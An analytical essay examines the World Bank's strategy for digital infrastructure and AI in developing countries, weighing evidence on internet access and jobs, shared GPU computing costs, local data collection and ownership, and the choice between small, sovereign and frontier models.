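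The Bank's strongest reply is that people are also excluded when they have no digital ID. Patchamuthu estimates that 3.3 billion people lack access to an official digital identity, and someone with no accepted proof of identity may be unable to open an account or register a phone. That is a good argument for giving people an ID, but it does not justify refusing food or money to those who lack one. The principles are also voluntary, and a government can adopt a digital ID system faster than it can build an independent regulator. The Bank's target of 400 million people using digital services gives it a reason to count successful users but not the people the systems turn away. It could make the safeguards more convincing by requiring a manual alternative in every benefit scheme it finances and publishing how often identity checks fail.

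### What internet access does for jobs

The World Bank says that fast internet raises a person's chance of having a job by "up to 13 percent". It names no study, but the figure matches the highest main estimate in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), by the economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen. When undersea cables reached Africa's coasts around 2010, internet speeds rose mainly in places already connected to a backbone network. Hjort and Poulsen compared employment changes there with those in places slightly further from the network. Employment rose by 6.9 per cent more in the connected places in one set of surveys and by 13.2 per cent more in another. These increases are relative, so a 13 per cent rise would take an employment rate of 60 per cent to about 68 per cent.

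Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that the jobs had moved from unconnected areas. The gains were mostly in skilled occupations, though less educated workers also benefited. Data on companies in some countries suggested that more firms had started up and existing ones had become more productive.

The result is less certain than the Bank's use of it implies. In a 2024 comment, the economist David Roodman reanalysed the data and found that most of the results did not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. One problem is that the original study counted a place as connected if it was within about 500 metres of a backbone line, but the published locations in some of the surveys were deliberately shifted by several kilometres to protect people's privacy. Researchers using that data cannot reliably tell whether a household is within 500 metres of a line.

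Two studies of mobile broadband, by economists from the Bank and GSMA, look more directly at poverty. In Nigeria, they followed the same households through three rounds of surveys between 2010 and 2016 and matched them with operators' maps of 3G and 4G coverage. Extreme poverty fell by about 4 percentage points after a year of coverage and by about 7 points after two years or more, compared with households not yet covered. More people worked, especially women. A similar study in Tanzania found higher household consumption, more wage employment and a shift away from farm work. Young, skilled men gained the most.

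Following the same households removes fixed differences between them, but it can't rule out that operators built first in places that were about to grow anyway. The size of the Nigerian effect is also hard to explain, because it is an average for everyone with coverage, including people who never went online. If a third of covered households used the internet, poverty among those users would have had to fall by about 21 percentage points, unless their neighbours benefited too. Some neighbours probably did, for example through new local jobs or money from relatives, but the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

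Even on the favourable estimates, bringing 600 million people online would close only 2 to 4 per cent of the gap of 780 million that the Bank cites between young people reaching working age and jobs. This assumes that all 600 million would otherwise have stayed offline, that two-thirds are of working age, and that 60 per cent of those already have work. Employment increases of 6.9 to 13.2 per cent would then mean about 17 million to 32 million more people in work. The calculation is generous, because the Bank will probably count many existing users towards the 600 million, and because the people still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those whom fast internet reached first.

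The studies give more support to the claim that people find better work than to the claim that more people find work. In Tanzania, people moved from farming into wage jobs or their own businesses, which could raise a family's income without much increase in the number of people employed.

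## The plan for AI: computing power, local data and skills

The strategy's fourth area is preparing countries for AI. The Bank groups what they need into four Cs: connectivity, compute, context and competency. Patchamuthu counts electricity as well as digital networks under connectivity, so the plans for cables, towers and power lines already cover it. Compute means AI chips, data centres and cloud services. Context means data, especially data about local conditions and in local languages, and competency means skills.

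Most tools need all four. For example, a health ministry could rent enough computing power for a voice service in Bemba and still be unable to build it if nobody had recorded enough Bemba speech to train the model.

### Computing power

Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, a blog post published the week before the launch. Only 5 per cent of the region's data centres are ready for AI, which needs much more power and cooling per machine than ordinary record-keeping.

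How much this matters depends on the task. A team that fine-tunes a small model needs powerful processors for a few days, then perhaps none for months. A service that answers callers needs less power, but all day. Either could rent machines abroad over the internet. The Bank says in the same post that cloud services have made powerful AI tools cheaper and easier to get.

Companies seldom build data centres in small countries, because they can't count on enough customers. The World Bank's *Data Infrastructure for AI* (2026) describes how the Group tries to create this demand. IBRD finances governments' use of commercial cloud services, so that the state becomes the first big customer. MIGA can back a government's long-term promise to buy, and IFC invests in data-centre operators. The Group has studied 15 priority countries to decide where the three institutions should act together.

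In Romania, IBRD is helping the government move up to 60 applications to the cloud, including payment systems and disaster warnings. Little of this is AI, but it gives cloud companies steady business. In Malaysia, IFC provided early funding for a 300-megawatt data-centre campus in Johor when commercial lenders would not. If each AI processor uses about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the campus could run 200,000 of them. The project shows that IFC can draw private money into data centres, but the main tenants will probably be large technology companies, so it does not show that local start-ups will be able to afford computing time there. The Bank also expects the campus to strengthen Malaysia's "data sovereignty". Malaysian courts will have some power over the campus because it is in the country, but its chips and software will still come from foreign companies.

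IFC's own economists are cautious about such investments. Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* that the gains "are not automatic" and depend on energy, skilled workers and sound regulation. They want governments to plan data centres together with the electricity grid.

### The shared computing initiative

The AI Infrastructure and Readiness Initiative would let countries share graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, and pay only for the time they use. It is to start with Africa and Latin America. According to IANS, the Bank sees this sharing as a possible alternative to expensive national data centres. Paul writes that the initiative "will offer" this capacity, while IANS writes that it "proposes" it.

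Press coverage of the launch contains almost nothing more. It does not report:

- who will own the machines, or where they will be
- whether universities and start-ups may use them, or only governments
- the price, and whether anyone will subsidise it
- how much money the initiative has, and from whom
- when it will start

The World Bank's *Emerging Technologies* describes a "market-driven approach" to data centres that relies on private capital, so private cloud companies will probably own the machines. The Bank might then negotiate a bulk discount or pay part of users' bills, either of which it could arrange fairly quickly. A new public data centre would take years to build, but governments would have more say over who uses it.

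### One ministry's server, or a shared one

The case for sharing GPU servers is that they cost almost as much idle as busy. As an invented but plausible example, suppose a server with eight GPUs costs $300,000, lasts four years and uses $1.80 of electricity an hour when it is working.

| Yearly cost | One ministry, 10% busy | Several users, 70% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Server, spread over four years | $75,000 | $75,000 |
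| Hosting, repairs and staff | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| Electricity | $1,600 | $11,000 |
| **Total** | **$121,600** | **$161,000** |
| Useful hours | 876 | 6,132 |
| **Cost per useful hour** | **$139** | **$26** |

A shared server costs more to run than one used by a single ministry, because someone has to manage bookings, bills and security, but each hour of use costs less than a fifth as much. Seven ministries that each need a server 10 per cent of the time would pay about $850,000 a year for seven servers, or $161,000 to share one.

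But a ministry that needs only 876 hours a year has little reason to buy a server. If a commercial cloud charges $3 an hour for each GPU, eight GPUs cost $24 an hour, slightly less than the shared server. The Bank's initiative therefore has to be a better option than renting from a commercial cloud, as well as better than buying. It could offer a subsidy, bills in local currency, help for beginners or machines that meet local rules. Without an advantage like these, it would duplicate a service that already exists.

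Users who share computing power also have to wait for it. When one server is busy 70 per cent of the time and jobs arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 2.3 times the length of a typical job, or seven hours if jobs average three hours. That is acceptable for training a model overnight but too slow for a nurse who wants an answer during a consultation. With ten equally busy servers in one pool, the average wait falls to about 13 minutes, because one of the ten is likely to be free soon. A regional pool would therefore have much shorter waits than several small national ones.

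The example leaves out several practical problems, including power cuts. Diesel power at 40 cents a kilowatt-hour would raise the electricity cost from $1.80 to $4.80 an hour, which is still small compared with the cost of the machine. A cut with no backup does more damage, because a training job loses any work done since it last saved. A shared pool could at least be located where power is cheap and reliable. *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (Simmonds and Isiadinso, 2025) recommends geothermal and hydroelectric power.

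A person texting a question to a distant server would not notice the tenth of a second or so that light in a fibre takes to travel 10,000 kilometres and back. Moving large files is a bigger problem than network delay. At 20 megabits a second, sending 500 gigabytes of recordings to that server takes more than two days.

The law may be a bigger obstacle, because some countries require certain personal data to stay within their borders. A health ministry that can't send patient records to a computing pool in a neighboring country would have to buy its own server at $139 an hour, unless the governments agree on common rules or the ministry removes everything that identifies patients.

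Chip exports are the least predictable part. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to some countries and has changed its rules repeatedly. In January 2025 it issued limits that would have covered most developing countries, then dropped them in May before they took effect. Delegates at a July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai warned that fragmentation could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026). Such a warning was likely at a conference in China, the main target of the American limits, but the risk is real for any computing pool that has to replace its chips every few years. Small models can run on older chips, which makes small AI less vulnerable than plans for large national models.

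### Gathering local data

A team building a voice service in Bemba might recruit a few hundred speakers of different ages and dialects. Some would read sentences aloud and others would describe pictures, which produces more natural speech. A second person would type out each recording and a third would check the text. If transcribing and checking an hour of speech takes ten hours at $4 an hour, and the speaker is paid $10, each finished hour costs $50. Two hundred hours would cost $10,000, excluding management and equipment. That would be a useful start for adapting an existing speech model. The team should keep all recordings from some speakers out of the training set and use them to test the model on new voices.

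Farm data often already exists but is hard to combine. One office may record harvests in bags and another in kilograms, and they may spell the same district differently. Labelled photographs of diseased leaves are more useful if they include the date, place and crop variety. People have to agree on units and codes and then clean up the old records, but donors are seldom eager to fund this work.

Health records need the same cleaning and much more protection. Removing names isn't enough, because in a village of 2,000 people, more than nine in ten would probably be the only person with their combination of sex and exact date of birth. A neighbour who knew someone's date of birth could then find that person's diagnosis. Replacing the date with an age band helps. Another option is to train the model inside the hospital so that the records never leave, although the trained model can sometimes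 reproduce parts of them.

The World Bank supports this work through loans for data systems and alliances with companies. THISDAY's *Google, World Bank Collaborate on AI-powered Infrastructure* (2025) describes a project that grew out of a pilot that Google ran free of charge in Uttar Pradesh, which helped thousands of people. The partners plan to help governments build open networks for farming, health care and training, using Google's Gemini models. People can use the services in more than 40 languages on simple devices. Every question a farmer asks also adds local data that government offices don't have. It shows what farmers want to know and how they say it.

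### Who owns the data

Several parties usually have rights over the same record, so "ownership" is a misleading word here. A patient has privacy rights, the clinic keeps the file, and the ministry may control the national database. Whoever compiles a collection of recordings may hold copyright in it, and the licence then determines what others may do with it. In the Uttar Pradesh case, the contract would have to specify whether Google may train its models on farmers' questions and whether the state could take the data to another supplier.

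An open licence lets a start-up in Lusaka use Bemba recordings free of charge, but it also lets a large foreign company use them to build a product and sell it back to Zambians. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of speech from volunteers and limits the use of the recordings to projects that benefit Māori. This protects the community, but a small language may get fewer tools if every developer has to negotiate for permission.

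Consent is meaningful only if people understand the purpose and can refuse without losing anything. A farmer who has to accept data sharing to get subsidised fertiliser hasn't freely consented. People may also agree to one use, such as a disease survey, but object to another, such as a lender setting interest rates from their harvest records. Health ministries often rely on public-interest laws and an ethics committee's approval instead of asking each patient. This is reasonable for old records, but it leaves patients heavily reliant on the committee's judgment. Withdrawing consent is also difficult, because a team can delete a voice recording in seconds but may have to retrain a finished model to remove the recording's influence.

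The World Bank says it helped more than 60 countries strengthen cybersecurity between 2014 and 2024, but neither cybersecurity nor the strategy's general privacy safeguards determine who may use a recording of a farmer's voice. Since the Bank will pay for much of the data collection, it could require a published licence and a named holder for every data set it finances.

### Skills

Three groups need different skills. Users have to judge whether an answer fits their case, as the stronger business owners did in the Kenyan trial. Engineers have to adapt the model and keep it running. Officials, the easiest group to forget, have to write contracts, check results and notice when a supplier is overcharging.

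Many officials already use AI without much guidance. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* reports that adoption was often informal and limited to individual tasks across the 60 economies surveyed. Poor data, missing skills, old computer systems and weak oversight held governments back. The Bank warns of "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. A clerk who pastes a citizen's benefits file into a public chatbot to save time may break privacy law. A ban alone would probably make such use harder to detect, so training would work better if staff also got an approved tool.

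The Bank offers basic digital training, courses for particular jobs and help for governments. Its digital centre in South Korea, announced in December 2025 (World Bank, 2025), provides technical guidance and hands-on training for officials and local experts. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Mauritania and World Bank Expand WARDIP Programme to Include AI Infrastructure* that the Bank and Mauritania's government agreed in June to add money to a West African digital programme and extend it to AI infrastructure and skills. Combining infrastructure with training is probably better than training alone, because people forget skills they have no equipment to practise.

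The Bank's descriptions of its AI training give no numbers for how many people found work or were still using their skills a year later. Those numbers matter because the effects of training can wear off, as they did for the Kenyan businesses taught by text message. The Bank also has less experience of teaching skills than of building networks. Courses can't make up for poor schooling either, and the Bank's October blog post lists gaps in adult literacy among the things that hold back AI in South Asia.

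### The hub, the repository and a rival plan

South Korea's planned AI hub would bring together the World Bank's centre and others. Finance minister Lee Hyoung-il told the Seoul summit that the aim was to exclude "no country or individual" from the benefits of AI, The Korea Herald reported. The newspaper gave no budget or opening date. A joint hub could spare a small country from dealing with six banks that each have their own forms and advisers, but it will help little if the centres only move closer together and keep separate programmes.

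The Bank's AI repository is further along. According to the World Bank, the first phase of this public website lists more than 100 uses of AI from over 65 countries and includes guidance for project teams. A ministry planning a crop-disease app can look up who has tried one before. However, the number of entries only measures activity, and a tool that didn't help farmers can look much like one that did. The repository would be far more useful if every entry gave the cost per user, linked to any trial and recorded whether the service was still running.

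Two weeks before the Bank's launch, the United Nations Development Programme and GSMA signed their own partnership on African AI. Whitehead (2026) reports in *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* that the partnership's stated priority is better access to computing. The two plans overlap and could help each other by pooling demand, since two half-used pools of computers would lose much of the saving that makes sharing attractive. African mobile operators could host some of the machines, because they already have buildings with backup power and fibre.

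### Why pilots stay small

The most practical objection to the Bank's plan is that development banks are good at starting pilots but poor at turning them into lasting services. Kunal Walia of the consultancy Dalberg argues this in NextBillion's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* (2026). Development banks have paid for an AI tool for tax officials in Armenia, experiments with towns in Chile, and data centres in Thailand and Azerbaijan. Walia thinks each project is worthwhile, but he also thinks the banks are funding "components rather than systems".

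Walia's example is primary health care. A community health worker needs help with diagnosis, less paperwork, a way to refer patients and a list of those who have missed a check-up. A tool for any one of these makes an interesting pilot, but using them across a country also requires shared patient records, privacy rules, a connection, training and a phone for every worker. Walia says phones and tablets are what banks most consistently underfund. He wants banks to finance all this in one programme, deploy the first tools within 6 to 12 months instead of two years or more, and keep supporting them after the launch.

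Money is another reason pilots stop. At the earlier estimate of 5 cents a question for a voice service, serving 5,000 farmers who each ask two questions a month costs $6,000 a year, which a company can easily donate. Serving five million would cost $6 million a year, which a ministry would have to find in every budget. A government that has built everything around one company's model may then have little choice about the price. The World Bank advises governments to keep their systems compatible with several suppliers, and Walia warns that early choices about data and models are expensive to reverse.

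The World Bank accepts much of the criticism. It wrote in May that promising AI pilots "rarely scale responsibly" in countries without the four Cs. In response, it plans to run larger joint programmes across the Group that build supply, demand and rules together, and to track jobs, private investment and use. It also plans ten standard solutions that countries can reuse. In the question session where the Bank presented its repository, its digital specialist Johan Bjurman Bergman described a more gradual method, which is to pick a few services, sort out their data, and then build shared systems that others can use.

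Bjurman Bergman's method looks safer than Walia's. Walia wants governments to get five things right at once, across ministries that rarely plan together. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready on time, all five would be ready only 33 per cent of the time. The Bank's record with complicated government computer projects is no better than that. Dalberg also sells the kind of advice Walia wants banks to fund more of, though his point about support after the launch holds no matter who provides it.

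*From Divide to Delivery*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that the Bank's assessment of how ready governments are for digital services does not steer finance to the local start-ups and universities that adapt tools. It recommends pilots that several countries run together, which would spread the cost and show early on whether a tool works outside the place where it began.

Some pilots should end. Expanding the Kenyan business assistant unchanged, for example, would have been a mistake. Before each pilot starts, the Bank could set the conditions for expanding it, including what result the pilot must achieve and who will pay once the Bank's money runs out.

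## Whether small AI is the right choice for poorer countries

Few of the Bank's critics deny that cheap, narrow AI tools can help people. They disagree with the Bank about what else a poor country should spend its money on and how much it loses by relying on models built elsewhere.

### The case for starting small

In a post a week before the Seoul launch, the World Bank wrote that technology is no longer the biggest bottleneck. Anyone with an internet connection can rent a powerful model, but many countries lack the power supply, data and skills to put it to use. If that is right, a government that trains its own frontier model is paying to build something it could rent cheaply.

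Small tools also reach people sooner. The Center for Global Development points out that new infrastructure takes a long time to bring benefits, while text messages and voice lines are available today.

The main objection, which the Bank's own economists raise, is that tools designed for weak connections and basic phones work within those limits but don't remove them. The World Bank accepts that this restricts the scope and scale of what AI can do. Farmers can use a voice line to find out when to plant, for example, but a factory can't use one to run quality control. Ministers who are satisfied with such tools may also feel less pressure to pay for fibre.

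Some people also find the idea condescending. Gavi's *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution* objects that the "frugal AI" movement implies developers in poorer countries can't be trusted to make sustainable choices. It praises AI that runs on local devices, so its objection is to outsiders setting the limits rather than to small models. The World Bank denies that small AI means smaller ambition, and is planning a programme to help local AI start-ups grow. The rest of its strategy answers the objection better, because networks, cheaper phones and shared digital systems would remove some of the limits that small AI works around.

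### Debt and the conditions for business

Grigorian (2026), writing for the Center for Global Development, argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that governments with high public debt have little room for costly AI industrial policies, such as subsidies for a domestic AI industry. Grigorian adds that they often measure the full budget cost of these policies poorly. The paper recommends that they improve governance and create conditions in which businesses can use AI productively.

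A government's promise to buy computing can hide a cost. Suppose a government promises to buy $5 million of computing a year for ten years so that a company will build a data centre. The government pays nothing when it signs, but if ministries then use only 40 per cent of the computing, it pays $30 million over the decade for computing that nobody uses. The Bank's plan to back such promises with guarantees is open to this criticism.

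Some evidence supports putting business conditions first. About 23 per cent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 per cent in the United States, according to the World Bank, although firms in both countries can buy many of the same models. Firms that don't use AI mostly blame a lack of knowledge and high costs.

But even with a better business climate, companies would not find it profitable to serve small languages like Bemba. Advice to improve governance is also hard to follow for the governments that need it most. Grigorian's argument about debt is a far stronger objection to a subsidised data centre than to an advice line that costs $6,000 a year.

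Kunal Walia, whose NextBillion article criticised development banks for paying for separate components, would spend a great deal more. Walia puts the cost of AI programmes at tens of millions of dollars for part of a country and up to billions for a national rollout. Besides combining the components in one programme, Walia wants banks to:

- start from what it would take to transform a whole sector
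- use different kinds of finance for data centres, data systems and applications, because their risks differ
- refuse systems that can't work with other suppliers' products
- judge projects by whether people adopt and use the tools
- give governments expert advice before they choose a model

The advice would cover whether to use a large model in the cloud, a small offline model or an on-site "AI-in-a-box" machine. Walia thinks any of these could be best, depending on the network, power supply, devices and budget, so the article doesn't support small AI as a general rule.

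A heavily indebted government can't easily follow both Walia and Grigorian, because even a cheap loan from a development bank adds to its debt. It could borrow for one region first and expand only if people there benefit. That would limit the loss if the project failed, but other regions would have to wait.

### Countries that want their own models

Several governments want more control than a rented model gives them. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* describes three in Southeast Asia. Singapore identified a "strategic need" for its own language-model skills in December 2023 and launched SEA-LION. A Malaysian model, ILMU, followed in August 2025, and Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that stresses sovereignty over data, infrastructure and models. These governments care about how models are trained because the choice of training data affects the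 answers their citizens get.

India announced PARAM-2, a model for 22 Indian languages, in February 2026. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, a professor involved in the project, said the aim was for India to "shape its own AI future" (*India Launches PARAM-2 AI, a Sovereign Model for 22 Languages*, 2026). In Latin America, Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, worked with more than 60 institutions on Latam-GPT. The project's website calls it "an open alternative to the dominance of big tech companies" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*). Álvaro Soto, who leads CENIA, expects the model to support tools for local problems such as hospital logistics (IntelliNews, *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*).

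A national model can also be small AI, so such projects are closer to the Bank's position than the word "sovereignty" suggests. Latam-GPT is an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Fulcrum notes that building on Llama or Alibaba's Qwen is the cost-effective way to make a national model. PARAM-2 has 17 billion parameters, which take up 8.5 GB at 4 bits each, so it could run on a good laptop.

CENIA and its partners released Latam-GPT's weights in June 2026 without test results. *Local Knowledge at a Price* (Araujo, 2026) therefore compared Latam-GPT with the Llama model it came from and with two newer models less than half its size.

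| Test, score out of 100 | Latam-GPT, 70 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Qwen3.6, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning, in Spanish | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics, in Spanish | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Latin American local knowledge | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |

The extra training, on about 230 billion words of regional text, made Latam-GPT worse at general reasoning. This is a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites some of what a model had learned. But Latam-GPT gave the most correct answers about local food, places and traditions.

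Araujo attributes that lead to the regional text, but his own figures suggest the text explains only a small part of it. Latam-GPT beat Gemma by 8.2 points, but the original Llama had already beaten Gemma by 6.3, so the regional training added only 1.9. The other 6.3 points may reflect size, since a model with more parameters can store more facts. CENIA also produced the test of local knowledge, so the test could favour its own model.

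Araujo, who has published research with Soto, asks whether the region should train models at all. Newer models outperform a trained model within months, but any developer can reuse a good collection of local text. A service can also look up that text when it answers a question, without retraining a model. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* puts the cost of developing the model at $550,000, which may leave out much of the partners' staff time. The same money would pay for 11,000 hours of recorded and transcribed speech at the $50 an hour estimated earlier.

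Other critics doubt that such projects bring independence. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told IntelliNews that Latam-GPT can't realistically compete with the large global models. Its developers relied on commercial cloud computing at first. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* warns that national systems may be less capable, secure and resilient than foreign ones. Eduardo Levy Yeyati argues in Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) that success depends on the political will to keep paying for the technology and the institutions behind it.

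The developers reply that they never meant to compete with the leading laboratories. They also gained experience in gathering data and training a large model, which the test scores don't measure. That experience could be worth $550,000 to a region of more than 600 million people, but the case for repeating the project with every new generation of models is much weaker.

### One large model for everything

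A government could instead rent the best general model, rather than use a national model or narrow tools. Writers on development seldom recommend this. Wayan Vota comes closest in ICTworks' *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap*, which favours smart use of global models over national ones, but combines it with locally designed applications.

Falling prices make this option more attractive every year. The lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). At that rate, the price of a given level of ability halves every seven or eight months.

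If five million farmers each ask the voice service described earlier two questions a month, calls and speech software cost about $6.1 million a year whichever model writes the answers. The table assumes that a frontier model costs $10 per million tokens. Its middle row uses Mozilla's finding that an open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30 per cent of the price.

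| Model | Price per million tokens | Model cost per year | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $0.10 | $28,000 | $6.1 million |
| Large open-weight model | $3 | $830,000 | $6.9 million |
| Frontier model | $10 | $2.8 million | $8.9 million |

The frontier model raises the total cost of a question by a little under half, or about 2.3 cents. It would be worth the money if its better answer earned or saved a farmer $23 once in every thousand questions. That seems quite possible, so price alone is a weak argument for using a small model on a phone line.

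A frontier model still can't replace a narrow tool where there is no signal or where patient records can't leave the clinic. A better model also won't help much when people don't follow advice that is already good, as often happened in the Kenyan clinics, or when a farmer knows which fertiliser to buy but can't get credit.

### What a country gives up by running its own model

A country that wants a capable general model under its own control has to use an open-weight one. Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed model on public sale. Raschka counted the days since a closed model first reached Kimi's score. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best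 American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It is harder for developers to train models specifically for private tests, so the three-month figure may understate the gap somewhat. Mozilla also reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on professional work. Under the usual formula for such ratings, judges would prefer the closed model's work about 63 per cent of the time.

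Even a gap of ten months would matter little for most of the tasks the Bank has in mind. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, notes that open models cut costs sharply once they can do a given task, while closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible. Explaining fractions or sorting benefit claims doesn't get harder each year, so an open model that does it well today will still do it well next year. The gap would matter more for defending a payment system against attackers who use the newest models.

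But these gaps apply to very large models, which are far too big for a phone. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 TB, or 350 times the memory of a 4 GB phone. A server with eight GPUs of 192 GB each could barely hold them, with little room left for users' conversations.

Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token. This makes it faster but not smaller, because the next token may use a different 55 billion, so the machine has to store all 1.1 trillion. Even if a phone could store the model, it would have to read 27.5 GB for every token. At 10 GB a second, a 100-token answer would take more than four and a half minutes.

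A country therefore gives up much more if it can only afford small machines. Mozilla compared the best scores available on different hardware.

| Hardware available | Best open-weight model, points below the top closed model |
|---|---|
| As many machines as it needs | 3 |
| One server | 10 |
| One GPU | 23 |

A model running on a phone would rank lower still. In the Bank's comparison of model sizes, a phone-sized model matched the first ChatGPT on one exam about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out, which gives a rough idea of the delay. A country can avoid most of this loss by running a large model on a shared server that people reach by text or voice. This would require a connection, but not a foreign AI company's permission.

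It would also need people to keep the server working. In Mozilla's survey of developers, teams were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones. Those that gave up mainly blamed the work of running the models. In South Asia, 31 per cent of developers named a lack of specialised support, compared with 22 per cent overall. The regional breakdown doesn't include Africa, where the problem may well be worse.

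### Depending on a few suppliers

The World Bank wants countries to reduce their dependence by buying from suppliers in several countries and making sure they can swap one product for another. It points to India's UPI and Brazil's Pix as models. Many banks and apps share these payment networks, so replacing one provider doesn't require rebuilding the system. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a similar idea, "AI agency", as a country's ability to act on its own interests without making everything itself. NYU DRI's *The Infrastructure of Intelligence Is the New Development Divide* likewise argues that most countries need finance for access on flexible terms, not for ownership.

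Swapping models is harder than swapping payment apps. It is easy to check whether a payment arrived, but two models can give different advice about the same sick child, so a health ministry would have to repeat its safety tests before each switch. It would need the money and staff to do that.

Buying from many companies may still mean depending on two countries. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. The voice service could easily afford the increase. Open weights limit how far a developer can raise prices because other companies can host the same model, a protection that customers of closed models lack.

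Government restrictions are a bigger risk. The World Bank warns that AI could force poorer countries to choose between rival systems controlled by the most powerful nations. Open weights give some protection, because a ministry that has downloaded Kimi could keep running its copy even if it could not get later versions. If it lost access to all new models for a year, it would be about 15 months behind instead of three. That delay would be tolerable for farm advice. But the ministry would still depend on imported chips for its server.

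A sensible precaution is to rent the better foreign model and keep in reserve a smaller open model that has passed the same local tests. If the foreign model became unavailable or too expensive, people would get somewhat worse answers instead of none.

### Facts and aims

Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. These are findings that ought to change people's minds:

| Position | Evidence that would count against it |
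|---|---|
| The Bank: cheap, adapted tools first | People do clearly better with a frontier model over the same phone line, at a similar total cost |
| Grigorian: governance and business conditions first | Public AI services raise incomes even where governance stays weak |
| Walia: all the components in one programme | Projects that add one component at a time reach as many people |
| Regional models | A newer general model gives equally good answers when it can look up the same local text |
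| Global frontier models | Narrow tools get better results for less money, or suppliers often cut off service |

A large voice service could test the Bank's position fairly cheaply by randomly assigning callers to a compact or a frontier model. If the compact model gave good advice 70 per cent of the time and the frontier model 75 per cent, about 1,250 answers from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Marking those 2,500 or so answers would take a small team of farm advisers a few weeks. Measuring the effect on harvests would take longer and need many more farmers.

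Other disagreements are about what a country wants. A Chilean minister could accept all of Araujo's results and still pay for a regional model, because the minister wants to train engineers or dislikes leaving descriptions of Chile's history to a foreign company. Test results can show what that choice costs, but voters and governments have to decide whether it is worth the money.

In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) instead aims for poor countries to catch up with rich ones after AI and robots have taken over most valuable work. Exporting goods made with cheap labour would then probably no longer lift countries out of poverty. Proenca wants governments to do all they can to help their firms acquire productive machines that use AI. Advice lines and tutors would still help people, but they would give a country few of these machines. Proenca assumes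 such powerful AI and does not predict when it will arrive, so a government would have to judge how likely it is before moving money away from services that can help people now.
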